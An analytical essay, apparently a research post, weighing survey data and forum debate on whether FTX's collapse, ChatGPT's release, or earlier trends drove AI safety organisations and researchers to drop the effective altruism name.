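One commenter tested the claim about self-preservation with rough numbers. If AI has a 10% chance of ending the world, the field of AI safety removes a tenth of that risk, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work, then that researcher has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. That is worth 7,000 lives to an altruist, but someone who cares only about staying alive would gain more from a Covid vaccination, since the commenter put the risk of death from skipping one at three in a million. The essay's author conceded that selfishness was a poor reason to choose the career. But a field also needs support from voters, officials and governments, who can back precautions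 against pandemics or AI simply because they fear those dangers.

Eli Lifland had raised a more awkward problem earlier that August. By his rough estimates, if one leaves future people out, work on existential risk does about as much good as work on global health or animal welfare. Because EA ranks causes, it therefore needed longtermism to justify putting AI first, which a separate AI safety movement would not have to do. This gave people working on AI safety a reason to leave EA that had nothing to do with anyone's reputation. Alexander's post even lists the FTX Future Fund among longtermism's rising brands, without suggesting that it might become an embarrassment.

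### Organisations and student groups without the name

Several of the field's main institutions had never used the EA name. Stuart Russell founded CHAI in 2016, according to Transformer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Stanford Center for AI Safety to 2018 and that of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, to 2019. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, hosted a conference at Asilomar in California in January 2017, where AI researchers agreed on a set of principles.

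These organisations show that serious work on AI risk could go on under other names years before FTX fell, but because none of them had used the EA name, they aren't evidence that the share of organisations using it was falling. A university centre usually takes an academic name even if, like CHAI, it has EA money.

On 6 March 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced in *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* that it would stop using the Effective Altruism Foundation brand. The group studies how advanced technology, including AI, might lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. It had used the brand to coordinate EA in German-speaking countries, but handed that work to others in 2018 and moved to London. The staff explained that the old name no longer described the group's work and was easily confused with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wanted a new name that academics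 would respect, but kept the old one for their legal entities to save effort. Vollmer took part in the renaming a year before he wrote his notes. A commenter on the announcement welcomed it as a step towards giving EA and longtermism separate identities, so that each could attract newcomers independently.

Student groups began to change later, but changed faster. Ngo wrote the first version of the AGI safety curriculum in January 2021, and by spring 2022 groups at nine universities were running the course on technical AI safety. Most were EA groups, but the participants were often not involved in EA. At Georgia Tech, about 30 of the 33 people who took the course that spring had never been involved with the EA group that ran it. Georgia Tech now has a separate AI Safety Initiative, which a student, Gaurav Sett, founded in 2022.

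*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, posted on 30 June 2022, explains why students who already had EA and existential risk groups wanted another for AI safety alone. Such a group could have a clearer mission, a different pitch and a "bigger tent" for people with varying motives. Its organisers filled their website with research and said little there about existential risk. That October, Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) recommended the same approach, because technical problems had interested academics more than warnings of extinction.

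But the Harvard club began after a semester in which organisers had handed out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. They credited that outreach with much of the club's success. So although the name had changed, students still entered the field through people and ideas close to EA. A guide to starting such groups from around the same time gave a plainer reason for the new names: to most computer science students, "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers. Its author thought an AI safety name could help with marketing but didn't matter much overall.

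### How fast was the trend?

The debate of 2021 and 2022 shows that people had real motives for dropping the name, but it doesn't prove that the separation was coming anyway, because many of the people in it stayed. Seventeen months after Vollmer's notes, the Microsoft organiser was still asking for a new name. Nanda wanted effective altruists to stop leading with philosophy, yet in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) he wrote that he still identified as an effective altruist, and not as EA-adjacent.

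The causal claim depends on how fast the trend was already moving. In the invented example, the share fell from 60% in October 2022 to 30% a year later. If it had been 66% in October 2020 and 63% in October 2021, it was already falling by three points a year, and the trend explains only about three of the 30 points. If it had been 100% and then 80%, the trend explains about 20 points and leaves ten for the scandals, ChatGPT and their interaction. The arguments by Vollmer, Nanda and Alexander fit both histories, so they don't show how fast the share was falling.

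Even if the pace at which AI safety was separating from the effective altruism name before November 2022 were known, it might not have continued. Public indifference to AI risk could have slowed the separation if ChatGPT had not been released, and the new student groups could have sped it up if FTX had not collapsed.

A researcher could use archived web pages to measure whether AI safety organisations were already dropping the EA label before November 2022. This would mean listing every organisation that existed in each year from about 2018, including those that have since closed, and recording which ones described themselves as part of EA and which later stopped. For individuals, a survey could ask people who work on AI safety each year whether they identify with EA. Nobody appears to have published either kind of data, and the show of hands in 2019 is a poor substitute.

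The closest thing to a baseline is a list of university groups with significant AI safety activities that the student guide's author made in mid-2022. Of the 17 entries, 13 appear only under an EA name. MIT appears under both kinds of name, and the groups at Oxford, Stanford and the Mila institute in Montreal appear without EA. By November the author believed there were about 30 groups, but did not list the new ones. Their names, and when they chose them, would show whether students were already choosing names without EA before FTX collapsed.

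## What the scandals did to effective altruism's reputation

If the scandals drove AI safety away from the EA name, they must have made that name a liability. People may have thought worse of EA, or they may only have expected others to. The expectation alone would be enough to explain the separation, because a think tank that expects a senator's staff to dislike the words "effective altruism" has a reason to delete them from its website, even if nobody on that staff has heard of the movement.

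### The American public

Most Americans had no opinion of EA for FTX to change. Rethink Priorities tracks public attitudes to the movement with Pulse, a survey of US adults, and about 5,600 people answered its second wave between February and April 2025. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports results adjusted to match the population on age, sex, income, education, party and several other traits. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% claimed the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. People who said they understood EA therefore had to explain it in their own words. Only 1–2% of adults passed when the researchers accepted vague answers, and about 1% or fewer passed when an answer had to state a core idea clearly or mention someone linked to the movement.

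EA was about as obscure before the collapse as after it. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023), Rethink Priorities disputed a YouGov poll's finding that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA. In Rethink Priorities' own earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to know of EA, but 2.6% passed the strictest checks of whether they really did. In October 2023, after a year of news about Bankman-Fried, 16% claimed to know of it and 1–3% passed, depending on the check. Many more people know about the fraud than about the movement. In the 2025 survey, 20% of adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried.

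The few people who know of EA mostly like it. In 2025, 65–70% of them felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. But those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. These averages use a strict test of awareness, and a looser test gave 4.5 and 5.5. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large, but the gaps don't by themselves show that FTX lowered EA's rating by about a point among everyone who heard of it.

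The gap is only a correlation, though, and it could exist even if FTX had changed nobody's mind. Suppose everyone who met EA through a friend or a book rates it 5.6, whether or not they know about FTX, and everyone who met it through news of the fraud rates it 3.2. If half the people who know about FTX come from each group, their average is 4.4. FTX would still have hurt EA in this example by adding critics. Elsey made a similar point in the discussion of the results: some of the critics may have encountered EA only or mainly through FTX, so telling EA's admirers about the fraud would not necessarily turn them against it. The strict test makes such a mixture more likely, because mentioning a scandal counted as evidence of knowing about EA.

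Other differences between the two groups could matter too. People who follow technology news may be more likely both to know about FTX and to have read criticism of EA, and people who already disliked EA may have paid more attention to the trial of its most famous donor. To measure the effect of FTX, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they heard of it, or remind a random half of a sample about the fraud and compare the two halves.

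The numbers are also small, since one or two per cent of 5,600 is roughly 55 to 110 people. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reported that 51% of those who passed the strict test in the first wave were positive and 38% were negative. The positive share was at least 14 points higher in 2025, but the researchers could not distinguish the change from chance. A survey this imprecise could also miss considerable damage to effective altruism's reputation.

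At the end of the 2025 survey, people who had not heard of EA read a short description of it. Fifty-seven per cent liked the idea and 7% disliked it, slightly worse than in 2024. The drop was greatest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX is unlikely to have caused it, because these people had not heard of EA and awareness of FTX had fallen since 2024. Half of Republicans liked the description, compared with 67% of Democrats. An organisation seeking support from both parties therefore had some reason to be careful with EA's ideas, even among people who knew nothing of its scandals.

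### Students

Universities offer better evidence because EA recruited there and students were more likely to have encountered it. Rethink Priorities commissioned a survey of campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, while FTX's collapse was still recent news. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, reported that of the 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what effective altruism meant and where and when they had first heard of it.

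Those questions were poorly suited to detecting reputational damage. A student who had joined an EA reading group in 2021 and was disgusted by the fraud could answer both truthfully without mentioning it. A commenter on West's post pointed this out and suggested asking people directly what concerns or negative opinions they had about EA, if any. The 5.6% is therefore a minimum for the share of these students who associated EA with FTX, and only weak evidence of how many thought worse of EA because of it.

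The people running EA's student groups were not very worried either. In May 2023 CEA asked some of them how concerned they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn. West, then CEA's interim managing director, concluded that FTX's collapse had not much changed how people felt about EA overall.

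### Members of the movement

Inside EA the reaction was much stronger. Rethink Priorities was already running its 2022 survey of the community when FTX fell, and in December it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers the 1,312 people who answered them. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, only a month after ChatGPT's release and before Bostrom's apology and the TIME article. It also asked people what had changed because of FTX, so it comes closer than most of the evidence to isolating FTX's effect.

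Members rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. The median fell from 8 to 7. West described this as a drop of 0.5–1 point that left sentiment positive, at about 7.5. Several readers thought this description was too optimistic. Sarah Levin argued that half a point is a large part of the range people actually use, because these ratings usually fall between 7 and 9.5, and someone whose satisfaction was 3 would probably have left.

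Elsey then looked at the 951 people who had given both ratings. Satisfaction had fallen for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and risen for 4%. Most of the falls were of a single point. Elsey also worked out the "probability of superiority", which approximates the share who would say they had been happier before FTX if they had to choose before or after. It counts everyone whose rating fell and half of those whose rating did not change:

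0.427 + (0.5 × 0.532) = 0.693

The result was 69%, whereas it would have been 50% if FTX had made no difference. The change was therefore widespread, even though it was small on average.

People who have just lived through a scandal may exaggerate how happy they were before it, which weakens a comparison based on memory. But the main survey had opened before the collapse, so Rethink Priorities could also compare answers by the date they were given, without relying on anyone's memory. Satisfaction fell after the crisis began, at every level of engagement with EA.

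Among respondents, 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Fifty-eight per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that run the movement, such as CEA and 80,000 Hours, and 55% had concerns about the community and its norms, but only 25% had concerns about EA's principles. Members who doubt the institutions but still believe in the principles have a reason to continue the same work under another name.

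Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said FTX had made them less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. This is the survey result most relevant to the separation, although neither Rethink Priorities' own summary nor West's post mentions it.

However, the more priority respondents gave to AI risk and other long-term causes, the less concerned they were about EA and the less likely they were to say they would avoid public association with it. People who favoured global poverty and mental health showed the opposite pattern. If disillusionment with EA had been the main cause of the separation, the poverty side of the movement should have dropped the name at least as readily as AI safety did. But people who support a cause don't necessarily work on it, and a researcher who never lost faith in EA might still hide the connection from a government department.

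The survey probably missed some of the damage, because highly engaged members are more likely to answer and people who left in disgust may not have responded. Anger could also have led others to respond, which would bias the results in the other direction.

### Dropping the name without leaving

A year later Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again, and *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports 398 responses from December 2023 and early January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 soon after FTX fell, so the decline had apparently continued, but slowly.

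The new survey also asked people to recall their satisfaction after the collapse. Those who could be matched to their earlier answers had given an average rating of 7.4 at the time, but now remembered it as 6.9. This half-point difference is about as large as the whole drop that members had reported in 2022. The researchers suggested that people may instead have been remembering a low point after the earlier survey, when more details of the scandal had come out, in which case satisfaction had already begun to recover.

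Average satisfaction in the regular surveys of the EA community shows little change over a longer period. It was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a decline that is not statistically significant. These averages leave out people who quit, and newcomers raise the scores. Members who joined in 2024 gave an average of 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 gave 6.25.

Respondents' behaviour changed more than their satisfaction. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects. Far fewer said they had permanently stopped promoting EA (6%), stopped working on any EA project (4%) or stopped donating (about 3%). These figures cover only people who still answered surveys about EA.

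People who stopped attending events or donating tended to be dissatisfied, and often withdrew in more than one way. By contrast, people who stopped saying "EA" ranged from satisfied to dissatisfied, and were somewhat less likely to have made the other changes, apart from pausing their promotion of EA. Discussing the results, Moss thought this was compatible with members being completely committed to EA but judging it unwise to promote the movement while the press was attacking it. Another participant compared them to crypto enthusiasts who go quiet when prices crash and speak up again when they recover.

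This is the best survey evidence that fear of reputational damage mattered, because it shows that even satisfied members stopped using the term. But the researchers did not ask why they had stopped. By December 2023 the public had been talking about AI for a year, and someone who had switched to "AI safety" because listeners now understood it would have given the same answer.

FTX was only one of many reasons for dissatisfaction with EA. Of the 304 people who gave reasons, 22% named the way EA chooses its causes as a very important one, 20% named its leaders and 18% named scandals, including 13% who named FTX. Sixteen per cent complained that EA paid too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. Some people were therefore unhappy with EA because of its closeness to AI safety, which gave them a reason to leave EA but not to separate AI safety from it.

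### Whether activity fell as well

An anonymous EA Forum user gathered figures on what people did, rather than what they said in surveys about their feelings. In an October 2023 comment on West's post, the user reported that many different measures had clearly worsened after FTX collapsed. Most of the figures came from the public dashboards of CEA and EA Funds.

The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70%. Until December 2022, EA Funds had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. By September 2023, it had about 20% fewer than a year before. Activity on the EA Forum had been growing fast, then levelled off or declined.

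The suddenness of these changes is good evidence that FTX had something to do with them, but some of the declines had started earlier. Traffic to the movement's introductory page was already falling after February 2022, before publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* interrupted the fall. Donations through EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% below the same months of 2022 and 57% below those of 2021. Together, those percentages imply that donations had already dropped by about 44% between 2021 and 2022, while FTX was still in business. (2021 had been an unusually good year.)

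An outreach worker at 80,000 Hours replied that its figures had dipped in early 2023 but looked better overall, and that EA might be returning to a normal rate of growth. The compiler accepted the point about 80,000 Hours but answered that the numbers of subscribers and donors were falling, not just growing more slowly. Another commenter thought even flat figures were a bad sign, because interest in AI was rising fast in 2023 and a movement known for worrying about AI should have grown too. If it hadn't, the commenter argued, something must have offset the benefit.

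That last argument assumes that people newly worried about AI would have come through EA. If they could now go straight to AI safety, EA's figures might have stalled even without a scandal. EA also lost FTX's money, so a drop in new subscribers might reflect less spending on outreach. More cancellations would suggest disillusionment, but the newsletter's net figures don't separate cancellations from new subscriptions. The compilation shows that EA was less active after FTX fell, but leaves the reasons for later work.

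Activity has since recovered at least partly. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues) reports that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025. But CEA also made improving EA's reputation a priority in its 2025–26 strategy, so its leaders evidently thought that reputation still needed repair.

### Donors, officials and machine learning researchers

Low public awareness is almost no evidence of what the people who matter most to an AI safety organisation think. If 5,000 people shaped American AI policy and all of them associated EA with fraud, a random sample of 5,600 of the country's roughly 260 million adults would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. EA's reputation in Washington could therefore be ruined without the Pulse survey detecting it. Elsey and Moss did find higher awareness among people who had attended elite universities, where many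 officials and researchers probably studied.

The only evidence about donors is anecdotal. West collected impressions from people who raised money for organisations connected with Effective Ventures. By far the biggest effect was that FTX's own foundation had stopped giving. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding EA's growth as a movement, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. One organisation reported more interest from donors, perhaps because long-term causes had become more prominent. West's best guess was that, apart from the loss of FTX's money, fundraising for specific causes had hardly suffered and fundraising for EA community-building had suffered mildly to moderately.

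If West was right, AI safety groups did not need to abandon EA to keep their donors, but they had a mild financial incentive to present themselves as working on a specific cause rather than as part of a movement. The estimate came from people inside EA about six months after the collapse, and West published no figures to support it.

There is even less evidence about officials. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually "spooked" by FTX and found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. There appears to be no survey of policy staff that could test this guess.

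The same is true of machine learning researchers. In a comment on West's post, Vaidehi Agarwalla asked whether anyone had studied them, Bay Area technology workers, or academics at leading universities. Agarwalla suspected that people who knew about EA but didn't belong to it might think much worse of it than members or the general public did. West knew of no plans to find out, but he wanted data to test the various theories he had heard about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers. Nobody seems to have published such data since.

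The remaining evidence is testimony. One EA Forum commenter was almost certain that the movement had lost credibility with important people, and reported that friendly organisations, which the commenter did not name, had refused to associate with it publicly because of the EA brand, especially in the United States. Even if the account is accurate, it describes organisations that liked EA but worried about what their own contacts would think, so it is better evidence of that worry than of what the contacts believed.

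A name can also be a disadvantage without any scandal. Rethink Priorities ran experiments on whether to speak of EA, longtermism or particular risks, a question it said had long been debated with almost no data. In the one study that compared specific causes with broader labels, people liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risks about equally, and all three more than effective altruism. An AI safety group that wanted the more popular label would have chosen "AI safety" over "effective altruism". There is no matching experiment from before FTX collapsed in November 2022, so nobody can tell how much of that preference the collapse created.

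## Why people and organisations say they dropped the name

People's own explanations are the most direct evidence of why they stopped using the EA name. But the most detailed ones came after both FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, so either event could have shaped them.

In an EA Forum exchange, probably from late 2022, one participant asked whether AI safety could be its own community, with EA donors still funding the research. This person argued that safety techniques need to be popular and uncontroversial if everyone is to adopt them, and wanted to see alignment papers at conferences such as NeurIPS. They worried that many people saw the subject as "that weird idea coming from EA/rationalist folks". The likely date comes from another participant's prediction that EA would become more longtermist once people had digested *What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill published in August 2022.

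One reply warned that separating safety from the rest of machine learning could leave it like cybersecurity, where specialists patch the most obvious holes in what others have built. Another participant said that AI safety still needed EA as a source of talent. The argument for some distance from EA was that it would help win over machine learning researchers, which would have been just as good a reason without the fraud at FTX.

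### The working group of 2023

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited senior figures in the movement to discuss whether it should put less effort into recruiting people to EA and more into recruiting them to particular causes. The group included Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. The group's summary gives three reasons why effective altruists were debating this: the collapse of FTX, rapid progress in AI, and wider acceptance of concerns about AI risk.

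The members exchanged memos and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's image among the audiences they cared about. They met only twice, partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would affect anyone's decisions. Eight people then filled in an anonymous survey. In all but the first two rows of the table, 0 means strong disagreement and 10 means strong agreement.

| Question or proposal | Answers |
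|---|---|
| How much did FTX and associated events damage the EA brand? (0 = none, 5 = moderate, 10 = catastrophic) | 3 to 6, average 4.5 |
| Should outreach shift from EA to particular causes? (5 = no change, 10 = shift completely) | Mostly 6 to 8, one 3 |
| Replace at least one of CEA's three annual EA conferences with one about existential risk or AI risk | 7 to 9, average 7.9 |
| Replace all of them with conferences on particular causes or questions | Three people 6 to 9, five people 1 to 4 |
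| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |
| Take "EA" out of the EA Forum's name | Three people 6 to 8, five people 1 to 4 |
| Avoid big media campaigns about EA for now | Seven people 6 to 8, one 4 |
| Have Open Philanthropy fund promising AI safety community-building generously | Seven people 7 to 9, one neutral |

The average rating for damage was a little below "moderate", and nobody rated it above 6. All eight rejected giving up the term. They still wanted newcomers to hear more about particular causes and proportionally less about EA, although several worried about cutting outreach that had worked well. Those who supported a conference on existential risk mainly wanted to learn from the experiment, and the members disagreed more about whether it would be a good permanent change.

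Some of them also had a reason unrelated to reputation. Six of the eight agreed that a significant fraction of EA outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more open about its focus on existential risk and longtermism. Recruiting people openly for AI safety would fix that problem, which would have existed without FTX.

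The summary adds that Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist side of EA expected to spend proportionally more on particular causes and less on EA. It says the group provided "helpful food for thought", but that the team was already moving in that direction. This does not establish that the shift began before the bankruptcy, because the group started work four months after it. A shift that began in December 2022 would fit the remark as well as one that began in 2021.

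A commenter from EA NYC, the New York group, pointed out that nobody on the panel worked directly with local members. The commenter feared that funders would let established EA groups decline and pay for new organisations without the EA name. Such a policy would make people's stated reasons for dropping the name harder to interpret. If a funder lost confidence in EA's brand because of FTX and began to prefer AI safety groups, a student organiser might choose an AI safety name to get funding. The organiser could truthfully say that the reason was money, and might never have thought about FTX.

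### What Anthropic's leaders said

The best-known examples of people distancing themselves from EA come from Anthropic. In March 2025 WIRED quoted Daniela Amodei, the company's president, saying she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

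*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a pseudonymous EA Forum post, listed the ties that made these answers look strange. Daniela Amodei is married to GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) confirmed with the company. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell, who used to be married to MacAskill, was the 67th. CEA's chief executive sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Bankman-Fried was an early investor, which gave Anthropic a more specific reason than most organisations to avoid the subject.

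Commenters disagreed about how to read the answers. One quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked for donations to charities GiveWell recommended. Others thought it unfair to hold a wedding page against anyone. A commenter elsewhere noted that Askell displays her pledge prominently on her website, which would be odd if she wanted to hide her connection to EA.

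An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist also replied to burner2. The employee knew many colleagues who identified the same way and considered Anthropic far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company. The employee would not have given WIRED those answers, but thought almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their past statements for the most hypocritical ones. A reporter who visited the company in 2023 found some staff wearing clothes from EA conferences at the office, so the FTX scandal had evidently not made everyone there hide the connection.

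Daniela Amodei later gave a warmer answer, comparing the relationship to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. According to the profile that quoted her, the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the EA label, which had become a target for criticism after Bankman-Fried's fraud. Some forum members thought the ridicule that followed the WIRED article had made the earlier answer impossible to maintain, though one of them also found the new answer more accurate. If the profile is right, the company's leaders were declining a name they had never used in public rather than dropping one.

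Neither Amodei nor Askell told WIRED that FTX was the reason for their distance from EA. burner2 inferred that Anthropic had made a decision about communications, probably because some people think badly of EA. Neel Nanda agreed that many do, especially in AI and technology, and attributed this to Bankman-Fried and to a widespread belief, which Nanda considered false, that EA was behind the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. An executive who avoided the label in 2025 could have had either event in mind. Anthropic has since acquired political enemies as well, including allies of President Trump. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported their campaign against Dario Amodei.

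### Is "EA-adjacent" a reaction to FTX?

In an April 2025 post that he labelled "incomplete speculation", Matt Reardon argued that the answers in WIRED were typical of a habit that had spread through the movement. He said that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 now called themselves "EA-adjacent", or something vaguer, although they had not changed their minds about EA's core ideas.

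Reardon accepted the obvious explanation, that people wanted to get away from a name that had become embarrassing, but he was puzzled that they would deny a connection to EA when denial works so badly. He argued that anyone who asks an executive about EA probably knows about the connection already, and that an evasive answer looks worse than the connection does. He suggested that a candid answer would take only a sentence or two. For instance, an executive could say that she had spent several years on EA projects and sympathised with the core ideas, but saw her present work as distinct.

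Reardon considered several reasons why clever people would choose a worse answer. Those born between about 1985 and 2000 may have learnt at university to fear guilt by association. Some may have hired communications advisers who told them to offend nobody. Others may have privately defined EA as something like "ruthless utilitarians" so that they could deny belonging to it with a clear conscience. He put most weight on trauma. Within about a decade, some of these people had watched a student philosophy club become a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it. The movement then lost more than half of that money in two or three days, and its most recognisable supporter became notorious. People who had built their lives around EA assumed that everybody blamed them, when most of the public had barely heard of the movement. In Reardon's account, the strategic arguments came afterwards.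 Members told one another that the brand was toxic, or that it was savvier to be "AI people", and this sounded wise because respected members were saying it.

His theory fits survey findings that few Americans know what EA is. It fits less well with the December 2022 survey of the movement, in which people who gave more priority to AI risk were less likely to say they would avoid public association with EA. If trauma were the main cause, the people who later moved furthest from the name would probably have shown more of it at the time. Nanda also disputed Reardon's view of outsiders. Reardon told Nanda that perhaps 20% of people in technology had heard of EA and that they gave it little thought. Nanda believed the share was a fair bit higher among people working on AI in Silicon Valley, but neither cited a survey.

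Fear of being linked to EA can do the name lasting damage, even if the fear is mistaken. Marcus Abramovitch, in a comment on the Anthropic quotes, argued that both the fraud at FTX and people's cautious reaction to it had hurt EA's name. Each person who drops the label avoids a small risk but leaves it with one fewer respectable user, which harms those who keep it. Reardon made the same point in a footnote. If they are right, people might still have been dropping the name in 2025 because others dropped it in 2023, long after most outsiders had forgotten about FTX.

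The replies to Reardon offered other motives, several of which predated the scandal. One person, involved in EA since 2012, had become "EA-adjacent" after raising concerns about a popular blogger with CEA's community health team and other prominent members, finding their response weak and feeling betrayed. Another commenter objected that the concerns rested on factual errors. The first replied that this was irrelevant to why people distance themselves, since those who feel betrayed by leaders will do so whether or not the leaders did anything wrong. FTX could have had the same effect, leading people who blamed EA's leaders for missing the warning signs to leave out of anger rather than concern for appearances.

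The same commenter thought that people also avoid the name because outsiders misunderstand it. An effective altruist may hesitate to use it, just as a liberal Episcopalian may hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to somebody who has only ever met Mormons. A newcomer who discovered EA well after FTX's collapse had resolved never to use the label in public for a similar reason. The newcomer thought it would make most listeners picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and probably works in technology or finance, and would tell them little about how that person chooses charities. A third commenter believed that any label makes a speaker less credible. A New York Yankees fan who predicts that the Yankees will win the World Series is less convincing than somebody who merely follows baseball, and an AI researcher who belongs to a movement may likewise be less convincing when warning about AI.

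Disagreement about AI could matter more than any of this at Anthropic. Many effective altruists regard it as an open question whether anyone should try to build AGI yet, and Anthropic is already trying. One commenter thought this gave its staff a better reason than FTX to distance themselves from EA. An Anthropic employee had noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company also came from people associated with EA. Some people who oppose AI development have dropped the name too. A former researcher at Rethink Priorities gave it up to work on PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, after concluding that EA had narrowed to careers and technical safety research. This person argued that anyone who kept the name shared responsibility for what the movement's leaders did with it.

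Another commenter said that far more people from EA had influence in 2025 than in 2018, and that people with influence have tactical reasons not to say what they think. The commenter who had felt betrayed replied that influential people would have a tactical reason to claim the label if it were widely admired. On this view, influential people hide a label only when it is disliked or misunderstood. That would be an interaction (the I in the earlier sum), in which AI's rise gave people in the field influence to protect and the scandals gave them a reason to hide the label.

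Some people had also refused the label before the scandals. A British commenter recalled that many people working in EA's cause areas, the commenter included, would not have called themselves effective altruists before 2020. The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody had asked these people before, and they were now giving the answer they would always have given. Reardon was unimpressed by people who say they don't use labels, because anyone can explain how far a label fits. That may be a fair criticism of how they respond, but it doesn't address the timing. If journalists began asking people about EA only after FTX made it newsworthy, the number of denials would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

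### From EA to "AI safety"

Reardon gave more weight to causes other than FTX in his later essay, *The soul of EA is in trouble*. According to him, many people who now identify only with AI safety believe that EA pointed them to the right problem but has nothing more to teach them about it.

His main worry was that they would forget why they had chosen the problem. An organisation might moderate its message to gain influence that it planned to use later against extinction risks, but by then its staff might care more about the influence. He also thought people copied those above them. Organisers saw that the most important people in the field ran think tanks and met officials, and no longer debated population ethics or their personal donations, so the organisers dropped those subjects too. People who changed labels because others did may have no reason of their own to report. In that case,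 the motives of the first prominent people to switch would matter much more than those of the many who followed.

MacAskill, who had suggested in 2023 that AI safety should have its own movement, put some of the blame on how EA's leaders responded to FTX's collapse. In his October 2025 essay on EA in the age of AGI, he wrote that the core of the movement had then adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for EA's brand instead of which ideas were true, important and underappreciated. He sympathised with the caution of the first months but thought it had lasted too long and had failed to help the brand. Its main effect, in his view, had been to make EA's online discussions less lively and convince more people that EA was a "legacy movement".

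The essay also describes MacAskill's conversations with long-standing effective altruists who now focus on AI. He found that they felt "an intense love of EA" and would be glad to see it revive, but were busy and had not thought about what they could do for it. This explanation involves neither trauma nor strategy, and it may be true of many people. But the people he spoke to were talking to one of the movement's founders, so they had some reason to sound fond of it.

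Groups also have reason to avoid the name when other organisations are reluctant to be associated with it. The forum commenter who reported that friendly organisations would not associate with EA in public was speaking for EA Netherlands. Asked where the problem was worst, the commenter pointed to very online Americans, both on the "woke" side and among those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The second group would probably dislike a movement that warns about AI regardless of who had funded it. So even if an organisation truthfully says it dropped the name because partners objected, their objection may have little to do with FTX.

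### Why stated reasons can mislead

People may give a strategic reason for avoiding the name when they are really embarrassed by it. One commenter on Reardon's post said they found it hard to tell why they sometimes called themselves EA-adjacent. They thought the typical effective altruist was more hardcore than they were, but they also worried about future jobs, wanted to be liked by whoever they were talking to, and suspected that part of their brain was always tracking status. They might tell themselves that they were carefully persuading somebody to care about AI safety, when the real reason was that EA had become unfashionable. Reardon thought that most of the evasiveness was not deliberate, in which case even an honest person could give the wrong reason.

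People may also blame a scandal for a change they already wanted. Vollmer thought in March 2021 that organisations should consider giving the EA name less prominence. Someone who agreed with him then but acted in 2023 could cite FTX as the reason, and few colleagues would have argued. FTX is also easier to explain to friends who still belong to the movement, because it puts the blame on Bankman-Fried, than saying that EA is wrong about AI or that its members are tiresome. West reported that a number of people he had wanted to hire for leadership positions in EA had declined because they didn't want EA Forum users criticising their personal lives. People would rarely give that reason in a public announcement.

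The two mistakes push in opposite directions, so counting stated reasons does not reveal how many organisations FTX really moved. Suppose that 100 organisations drop the name and 25 of them blame FTX. (These figures are invented.) If half of those that FTX moved give some other reason, and nobody else blames it, then the true number is 50. If every organisation that FTX moved admits it, but a tenth of the others blame it wrongly, the true number, *x*, is given by

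*x* + 0.1 × (100 − *x*) = 25

which makes it about 17. The same 25 statements could therefore mean that FTX moved half of the organisations or only a sixth of them.

Where people speak also affects what they say. Most of this debate took place on the EA Forum, which people who have left effective altruism altogether are less likely to read. One commenter wondered whether people who had become EA-adjacent because of FTX were on the forum at all. Another replied that many were, at least as silent readers, and that they used the term "EA-adjacent" mainly "in polite company".

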